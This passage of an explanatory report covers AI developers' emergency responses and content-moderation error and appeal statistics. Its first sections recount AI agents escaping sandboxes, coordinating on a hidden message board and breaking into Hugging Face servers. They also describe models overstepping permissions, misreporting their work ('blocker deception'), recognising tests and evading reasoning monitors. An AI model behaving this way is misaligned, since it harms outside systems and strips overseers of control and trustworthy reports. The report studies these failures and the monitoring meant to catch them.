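Engineers could probably have closed both gaps quickly, but the model would have kept looking for others. OpenAI paused access instead. Staff found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions as a session went on, a problem that a patch for the GitHub incident would have missed. They trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that reads the whole session, pauses it if something looks wrong and prompts the user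 to check.

### Replaying past failures

Before restoring access, OpenAI retested the model in some of the situations where it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

Some of the misses are not very reassuring. In one, without a good reason, the model explored other machines and tried to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated that as minor because nothing happened, the rating depended partly on luck.

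OpenAI used only a small set of cases and could not reconstruct them perfectly. The model also behaves somewhat randomly, so it did not always attempt the same thing again. These limits make it hard to tell how many violations the monitor would miss. For example, if OpenAI replayed 30 sessions and the monitor caught a serious violation in every one, it could still be missing almost one violation in ten, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the model repeated its violation in only 15 of the 30 sessions and the monitor caught all 15, the possible miss rate would rise to nearly one in five, because the other sessions would not test the monitor.

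The replay also covered only failures that somebody had already noticed, so it would not include any kind of misbehaviour that both the old controls and the staff had missed.

Later experience is therefore better evidence than the replay. By July 20, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version strict and was still tuning the safeguards to interrupt people less often.

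### A fix that failed the same day

Meanwhile, OpenAI had missed another, worse problem. It tests its models' hacking skills with fewer safeguards than customers get, to learn what the models can do. Each agent is a copy of a model that works on its own task inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In May and June, agents in training got around this isolation, reached the internet and used an internal software service as a message board to share what they had found.

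On July 4 the agents' activity crashed that service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed a known weakness and removed exposed credentials. By July 8 they had rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents regained internet access and set up a new board that same day. By July 11 they were running code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to their test. OpenAI did not notice until July 19, when an alert flagged unusual activity on its own systems.

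The first fix treated the problem as a weakness in one piece of software. Even after the break-in, OpenAI at first saw it mainly as a security issue, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges. The longer investigation looked at why the agents had behaved this way, and found several causes that rebuilding the service could not have removed:

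- Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had reinforced them.
- The agents rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.
- Most agents already had the correct answer, obtained by cheating, but had read online that the grading program also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did nothing for their scores.
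- Agents accepted goals from one another. One stopped because its planned action seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

The investigation also found a measure that would have been quick to apply. In a test built afterwards, running the model with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left these out of the hacking tests. It might not want them when testing raw ability, but it could have used them elsewhere.

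Some of the review's findings did not need weeks of work. In late May, an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The tests continued, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. Asking the other research teams whether they had seen agents leaving notes for each other might have revealed the board's use in an afternoon.

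OpenAI could also have kept the hacking tests off until somebody explained why agents had overloaded the service. That would have delayed some internal test results and probably prevented the break-in at Hugging Face that week.

The company later ran its monitors over records of the incident and concluded that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This test avoids one weakness of the earlier replay, because the records are certain to contain the bad behaviour. But investigators had already used what they learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about how well it would catch something new.

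### Restarting research one workload at a time

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers fairly soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. They then examined each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes first.

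Checking each workload is slow, but if OpenAI could only have paused or restarted the whole research system at once, it would have had to either restart unsafe work or delay safe work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, which makes sense because that research was needed to judge whether the other work could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7 it decided that one of these, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. When the company described the pause on August 18, its largest planned training run and many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold.

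The slow review produced a rule for the new monitoring system's most serious kind of alert. Staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false positive. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Despite these measures, there was another escape on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a kill switch failed. OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, this was the first such incident since the company took preventive measures. Chen said the other known cases all came from the same few models and the same flawed testing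 procedures in May and June. If so, the review may have dealt with the faults it studied but missed at least one other.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but had cancelled the launch by September 28. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less lazy than GPT-6 Astra but worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

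Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up when the task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra might well have scored higher on a test that only counted finished tasks, because a model that never stops to ask will finish more of them.

When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it had no launch test for flattery. By September 2026 it had tests for whether models stay within authorised limits, including one built from the Hugging Face incident for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. This test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, went beyond the target in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The model's system card reports that OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000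 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its programming tool. That is a much broader check than replaying a few known failures.

The previous version had a perfect score on this test, but the next one, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, regressed on the same general kind of behaviour. OpenAI has not said whether it failed this particular test. A developer therefore has to repeat its incident-based tests on every new version, however well the last one did.

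Holding a model back was also easier in 2026. OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face incident, and Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. The cancellation does not prove that OpenAI would withhold a model if its customers had been waiting a year for one.

Test results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only partly show whether the extra time fixed the faults. OpenAI published the system card on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. The highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported similar results on most alignment tests, especially those on agents' work, which suggests that the permission problem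 had shrunk. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI cancelled one model partly for misreporting its actions, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one form of honest reporting. The release may be defensible if the second model's fault was much smaller, but outsiders can't tell without a direct comparison.

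GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both behaviours make a long review less informative. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, running the test for another month will not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Why OpenAI could afford to wait

Few people lost anything while OpenAI studied these faults. Only its own staff used the long-running model. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause after the break-in affected research while customer products continued. Nobody outside OpenAI had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so no outside business depended on it, and users still had GPT-6 Astra. The withdrawal of Fable 5, by contrast, interrupted customers' work.

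The harm must also have stopped before the slower review begins. Pausing the long-running model stopped its unwanted actions, so another week of study put nobody at risk. But OpenAI's agents were still running between July 8 and July 19, and each extra day gave them more time inside other companies' systems, even though the models had few users or none. A developer deciding whether it can wait therefore has to consider everyone the model could harm, including people who don't use it.

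### Objections to waiting

OpenAI said that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its models have solved open problems in mathematics, and a two-week delay to a medical discovery could matter a great deal to some patients. But a pause may delay the next release by less than the length of the pause, since other work continues. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on September 3, less than a month after OpenAI decided that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

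Competitors may also keep developing models while one company slows down. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including ones anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Competition is a stronger argument against a long general slowdown than against fixing a known fault. The possibility that another laboratory's agents might have broken into Hugging Face later does not make the actual break-in less harmful.

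Publishing the results can also help competitors find their own faults. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The most serious objection is that companies mostly report on themselves. OpenAI chose the replay cases, rated the misses and decided that access could resume, and its account names no outside reviewer. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not answer a question about when its August slowdown began. The Australian government says that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national healthcare system. A company should warn a victim as soon as it knows of a breach, though it can reasonably take weeks to explain the fault.

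The Hugging Face investigation had more outside checking. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, investigated the models' behaviour independently and published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. The outside checking makes the account of that incident more credible than OpenAI's claims about the other two models.

Outsiders cannot judge the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra nearly as well. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford called for independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test it failed may leave the underlying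 problem in place, and he wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond that test. An outside group could provide some of that evidence by writing new tests of honesty and permission after the developer finishes its repairs, and keeping them secret until the model has taken them.

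## What do content moderation's error rates and appeals show?

AI developers withdraw models so rarely that nobody can calculate how often doing so is a mistake. Social networks remove hundreds of millions of posts every few months, often automatically and in a hurry. They let people appeal, and some now publish estimates of their mistakes. These figures are most useful to AI companies for classifiers and account bans, which also involve many separate decisions about individual users.

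### How Meta counts its mistakes

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains in *Precision* (2025) how it measures precision, the share of its removals that were correct. It samples content it has already acted on, in several languages, and people label each item as breaking the rules or not. Because labellers make mistakes, two may review the same item, and a third may settle any disagreement. Meta reports the result as a 95 per cent confidence interval.

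If precision is around 90 per cent, a random sample of about 3,500 removed posts is enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, whether the company removed a million posts or a billion. But the labellers apply Meta's own rules, so removing a harmless post under a bad rule counts as correct.

Meta first published these figures for the third quarter of 2025. More than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The company put false positives at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, as Nightingale reported in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

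To get those counts, Meta estimates precision separately for each kind of violation and then adds up the errors. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so a single average would mostly reflect precision on spam. If 92 per cent of 300 million spam removals were correct, but only 60 per cent of 8 million incitement removals were, overall precision would still be 91 per cent.

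### One removal in ten, one post in a thousand

Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. This is far lower than the error rate of one in ten removals because it counts the same mistakes as a share of all posts. Meta gives the total number of posts only as "hundreds of billions", so the example below uses round numbers that fit its figures.

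| 50 million wrong removals as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 million removals | 10% |
| 200 billion posts | 0.025% |

The second percentage is small mainly because Meta removes few posts. If a company deleted a million of those 200 billion posts at random, nearly every deletion would be a mistake, but the company would have wrongly removed only 0.0005 per cent of posts. The refusal rates that AI companies publish for their classifiers, such as 0.05 per cent of traffic, are also shares of everything users send, so they don't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. When harmful requests are rare, most of the blocks can be mistakes.

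Quarterly averages can hide a brief surge in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives "during a very brief period". Meta did not say how long this lasted. In the previous quarter, it wrongly removed about 570,000 items a day. Doubling that rate for one day would add another 570,000 wrongful removals but raise the quarterly total by only about 1 per cent. An AI company that reports its false positives once or twice a year could unintentionally hide a faulty classifier update in the same way.

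By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram seems to have improved, but its earlier figure of "more than 87 per cent" was only a minimum, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Over the same months, Meta was replacing human reviewers with language models, which had taken over about half of review requests by June, Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta says the models make 13 per cent fewer errors than people and find 10 per cent more violations.

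Some of Meta's staff are much more critical, telling the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they should leave alone (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, because a model that is better at spotting spam in English but worse at judging political jokes in Swahili could easily raise average accuracy.

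Precision also doesn't reflect how much a mistake matters. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators were locked out for several hours more. Precision counts this as one wrong decision, the same as wrongly suspending someone's personal account. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing, and the next day blamed security systems that had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts.

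### Did Meta miss more when it removed less?

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme and said it would allow more speech. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that wrongful takedowns fell by half between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025, and that total removals fell by as much as 50 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) also reports a drop in the amount of content Meta restored after appeals.

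If a company halves both its removals and its mistakes, its error rate stays the same, as when 50 errors in 500 removals become 25 in 250. Much of Meta's improvement probably came from removing less content. Meta had not yet begun publishing precision, the share of removals that were correct, so outsiders cannot tell how much its judgement also improved.

Removing less content is worthwhile if it doesn't leave much more harmful material up. Meta tracks this with prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed roughly level for most kinds of content.

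| Content | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook, late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted its detection software |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram, late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Changed reviewer training and how it labels samples |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook, early 2026 | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Used language models to close gaps |
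| Violent and graphic, Facebook, early 2026 | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic, Instagram, early 2026 | 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

The last two rises mean that people saw such content about a third more often on Facebook and 50% more often on Instagram, though the absolute changes were small. The Instagram figure for nudity may not reflect a real change, because Meta changed how it labels samples. Meta is also starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence. If similar models remove the content and measure what is left, they may miss the same things, and prevalence will look lower than it is.

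Prevalence also depends on the rules. Once Meta permits a kind of insult it used to ban, views of that insult no longer count towards prevalence. This may partly explain why the Center for Countering Digital Hate got such a different result, finding that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). If a company loosens its rules and then reports fewer false positives with no rise in violations, the report may be accurate, but somebody should also measure the harm against the old rules.

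### YouTube without its reviewers

In the spring of 2020, YouTube had to send many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic. It let its software remove more videos without human review, instead of limiting removals to what the remaining staff had time to check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company made this choice knowing that it would take down some harmless videos. The counts below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), which drew on YouTube's enforcement report.

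| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The extra removals seem to have been much less accurate than the usual ones. YouTube received 159,000 more appeals than in the previous quarter and reinstated 120,000 more videos. If its usual removals led to about as many appeals and reinstatements as before, roughly three quarters of the extra appeals succeeded.

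YouTube had prepared for wrong removals by assigning more staff to appeals. It had also stopped giving creators strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke its rules. Strikes can lead to creators losing their channel, so without one, a creator whose video was wrongly removed usually lost just that video temporarily. An AI company that has just tightened a classifier could similarly wait to count the new blocks towards account bans until it has checked a sample of them.

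The software was also fast. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that more than half of the removed videos had no views and over 80 per cent had fewer than ten, MyJoyOnline reported. Removing a video that early is an advantage if it promotes terrorism. But YouTube decided later that year to bring back human reviewers because the software was less accurate than they were.

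When Facebook lost reviewers, by contrast, its removals of suicide-related content dropped by 79 per cent and its removals for child sexual abuse by almost half, according to a Protocol report cited by Tubefilter. Facebook's approach would look better if judged only by successful appeals, because users whose posts stay up have nothing to appeal.

The YouTube figures are not a clean comparison of automated and human review, because YouTube changed its threshold for removal as well as its reviewers. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded, and some appeals concern videos that YouTube removed in the previous quarter.

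The 2019 baseline is slightly unreliable. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) put the success rate of appeals in the last quarter of 2019 at about 22 per cent. Google's notes on *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* say it later found that it had counted appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, and had recorded some videos as reinstated when they were not. Such errors could not explain the doubling in 2020 unless they were far larger than the notes indicate. In a later quarter shown in Google's *Transparency Report*, the company removed 9.5 million videos and reinstated 72,000 after 482,000 appeals, a success rate of 15 per cent.

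### Deadlines for taking content down

YouTube removed more content because it had too few people to check it. A legal deadline can also limit checking, even at a company with plenty of staff. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to take down material after a national authority orders its removal. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In February 2026, India cut its deadline for obeying official takedown orders from 36 hours to three.

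These laws make it riskier to leave content up than to remove it, so a reviewer who is unsure as the deadline approaches has a strong incentive to remove it. The EU can fine a platform up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue for persistently missing the one-hour limit. The US law protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no formal way to object.

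The EU regulation includes some protection against mistakes. An authority judges the material before the platform's deadline for removing it begins, the platform must keep removed material for six months so that it can restore it, and the person who posted it can complain.

There is little direct evidence of how much lawful content platforms remove because of these deadlines. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms in the EU made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. Mistakes caused by a legal deadline would therefore barely affect a platform's overall error rate. Meta's precision figures cover its own Community Standards, so they do not measure legal takedowns.

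Meta publishes how much content it restricts under local laws. The total fell from 84.6 million items in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the next six months, mainly because Meta made fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia. Some countries require the company to restrict content automatically and at scale. Nobody can have judged most of those items individually, but Meta has not said how many it restricted wrongly. The claim that short deadlines cause over-removal therefore rests mostly on the incentives those deadlines create and on what YouTube did when it ran short of time.

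Some short deadlines are still worth having. An intimate image can spread very widely in 48 hours, while somebody whose lawful picture is removed can usually get it back. The same reasoning would support a short deadline for switching off a tool like Grok's image editor.

### From notice to outside review

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out the fullest appeal procedure. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must notify the user and explain that they can complain to the platform, go to an outside dispute body or sue. People cannot contest a decision they don't know about, which was also the problem with Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

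Users can next complain to the platform itself, free of charge. In the law's first two years they appealed 165 million decisions this way, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, at 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's tally of the platforms' filings. It also varied widely between companies. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent of the decisions that users challenged, TikTok 46.2 per cent and YouTube 9.6 per cent.

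A reversal rate depends on how accurate the first decisions were and on how thorough and lenient the reviews are, so a low rate may mean only that the platform barely reconsidered. YouTube also suspended about 1.5 million users in those six months for making "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which might discourage some people from complaining. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that software often reviews the appeals at Meta too. If the same kind of model makes both decisions, it is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

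A user who loses can go to one of nine certified dispute bodies. The user pays nothing or a small fee, and the platform covers the cost. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the ruling. The best-documented body is Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and wait up to 30 days. If the platform doesn't send it, they may rule for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Of these, 72 per cent were defaults. When staff did see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time.

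| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The defaults make some published reversal rates misleading. Maynard calculates that 85.5 per cent of the disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's rate would be 88 per cent if it counted the defaults. A default shows that the platform failed to send the evidence, but it does not show whether the original decision was right.

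Winning a dispute may not get the post back either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. User Rights also lets a platform reconsider before the formal review begins, and platforms corrected their own decision at that point in 35.8 per cent of completed cases. This step is probably the part most worth copying, because it is quick and can settle a dispute without a ruling.

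Meta's users can also turn to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020 and whose rulings on individual cases bind the company, but it is slow. In November 2025 someone posted a fake video of a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. She and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026). The Board ordered Meta to take the video down on September 17, 2026, about ten months after it was posted. It based the decision on hate speech against refugees, according to its *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

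The Board does more good through its general recommendations. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025 and had committed to carrying out, or considering, 80 per cent. One led Meta to expand a short course that users can take to clear a first, minor strike. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the course had cleared more than two million strikes, which is more cases than any panel could have heard.

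None of these procedures is quick enough for an election. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court on October 10, 2026, 15 days before the presidential run-off, that Meta was restricting its accounts. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Wallace writes that Meta reported 17 measures to the court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could hardly review every restriction this quickly, but it can do so for a few accounts where a day's delay would do serious damage. An AI company could keep a list of hospitals and emergency services that get similarly fast review.

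### Why reversal rates do not measure error

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020 and reinstated 161,000 of them, or 1.4 per cent. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, then about half of all removals were wrong, or more than 5.5 million videos. The true number of wrong removals was presumably between these two figures, but the appeals data are not enough to narrow the range.

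People who appeal moderation decisions are not typical of everyone affected by them. Someone who posted an obvious scam will usually open another account instead of appealing, while someone who earns a living from their videos will appeal even with a weak case. Many people with a good case never appeal, because the post didn't matter much or they expect to lose. These tendencies bias appeal results in different directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

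Meta's own sampling suggests that about one in ten of its removals is wrong, yet Facebook and Instagram reversed between 30 and 40 per cent of the decisions that EU users challenged in late 2025. The two figures cover different regions and somewhat different kinds of decision, but the main reason for the difference is probably that people with good cases are more likely to complain.

Appeals are also poor at finding false negatives. A platform learns of some because other people see the harmful post and report it, and 39 per cent of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes came from people who wanted something taken down. Chatbot conversations are private, so if a model helps someone plan an attack, nobody else sees the answer, and the user will not complain.

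A change in the reversal rate is more informative than its level. If about the same share of people appeal as before but twice as many of them win, either the first decisions got worse or the reviewers got more lenient, and the company should find out which. Appeals can also point to a bad rule. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65 per cent of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods, such as drugs and firearms, though it reviewed only 100 such cases.

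### Appeals against AI companies

AI companies ban accounts too, and Anthropic publishes how many people appeal. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January and July editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
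| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. About the same share of banned users appealed, and their success rate tripled. YouTube's figures followed a similar pattern in 2020, when it knew its removals had become less accurate. Anthropic may also have banned people less carefully as the numbers grew. It may instead have become more willing to restore accounts, or started banning people for reasons that are easier to disprove.

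Many of these bans may have nothing to do with harmful use. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban. In October 2026, some users said they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Somebody wrongly banned over their location can prove the mistake with a document, while somebody accused of planning a cyberattack has to explain what they meant. Anthropic does not break down its totals by reason, so nobody outside the company can work out how often it is wrong about misuse. Publishing a breakdown would be easy and would reveal nothing useful to attackers.

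Banned users can log in to fill out an appeal form and export their data, which limits the harm from a wrong ban. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. A correct decision after two months would be little help to someone whose work depends on Claude.

OpenAI makes comparison harder because its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users can challenge certain decisions through an internal complaints process, and refers readers to separate data files for the details.

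The Digital Services Act gives chatbot users only partial protection. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about six social media platforms but none about chatbots.

### When a classifier blocks one request

A user whose single request is blocked generally cannot appeal in the DSA's sense, where someone reconsiders the decision and can reverse it. Fable 5's users can report a wrong block, and those reports may improve the classifier later, but by then the user has rephrased the question, accepted the fallback model's answer or gone elsewhere.

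Even a well-run appeal would be too slow for most blocked requests, since a programmer fixing a bug needs an answer within a minute or so. Anthropic would do more good by randomly sampling a few thousand blocked requests each month from the Fable 5 traffic it stores, having specialists label them and publishing the precision for each subject. The specialists would also need to check some requests the classifier allowed, especially those scoring just under the cut-off, because otherwise the company could improve its precision by blocking less.

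This would require reviewers to read private conversations, and they could not judge some dual-use requests without knowing who sent them. Meta's labellers have an easier job because they can usually judge a post by what it contains. An AI company could let its reviewers answer "cannot tell" and publish the share of cases where they do as well, which would show how many blocks depend on who is asking.

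### A post can go back up

Meta could restore the No Kings account without changing anything for its other users, but a decision about a whole model affects all its users at once. When OpenAI rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o, a user who preferred that version had no individual ruling to contest, and OpenAI could not have granted an appeal without keeping a faulty model running. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 were in a similar position, with no accusation against them to disprove.

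Sampling also can't give an error rate for model withdrawals, because a developer might make only two in a year, whereas Meta can check 3,500 removals out of hundreds of millions. YouTube's decision to rely on its software in 2020 is more like withdrawing a model than any of its individual removals is, because the company made one choice for everybody, under pressure, knowing that it would cause mistakes. YouTube could tell how many mistakes only because it kept counting appeals and reinstatements as before, and it brought its reviewers back once it had those numbers.

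## Which emergency decisions can be undone?

OpenAI could put an older GPT-4o back in about a day, but it could not take back the advice that the flattering version had already given. People who call a decision reversible may mean any of three things:

- Engineers can revert the technical change.
- Somebody can repair the harm that the decision did in the meantime.
- The company can change its mind without losing much money, trust or face.

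A decision can be reversible in one of these senses but not the others. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the government lifted its controls, but this didn't recover the days of work customers had lost.

The table rates eight decisions as if each had turned out to be a mistake. The ratings are judgements, and those in the first four rows apply only if the company kept a copy of whatever it replaced.

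| Decision | Can engineers revert it? | Can anyone repair the harm? | Can the company change its mind cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Yes, in minutes | Mostly, unless someone acted on a bad answer | Yes; few users notice |
| Classifier patch | Yes, quickly | Mostly; users lose time | Usually, though loosening a safeguard can look careless |
| Model rollback | Yes, in about a day | Partly; products built on the newer version may break | Fairly cheaply, if it happens once |
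| Full suspension | Yes, in hours | Partly; missed deadlines and lost customers remain | No |
| Account ban | Yes, in minutes | Yes after a day, much less after two months | Yes for one account, not for thousands |
| Report to the police | No; the company can only send a correction | Poorly, once officers have visited | No |
| Deletion of weights | No, unless a copy survives | No | No |
| Release of open weights | No | Only by building defences elsewhere | No |

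Deleting the weights is rarely urgent. A model that nobody can run does no harm unless someone steals it, and the company can reduce that risk by moving the weights to more secure storage. O'Brien and colleagues include destroying a model among their shutdown options, but a company that does so can no longer test whether the model was at fault. Retraining on the same data would produce a somewhat different model.

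### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. This was a planned product change, not an emergency decision. OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying users got the old model back.

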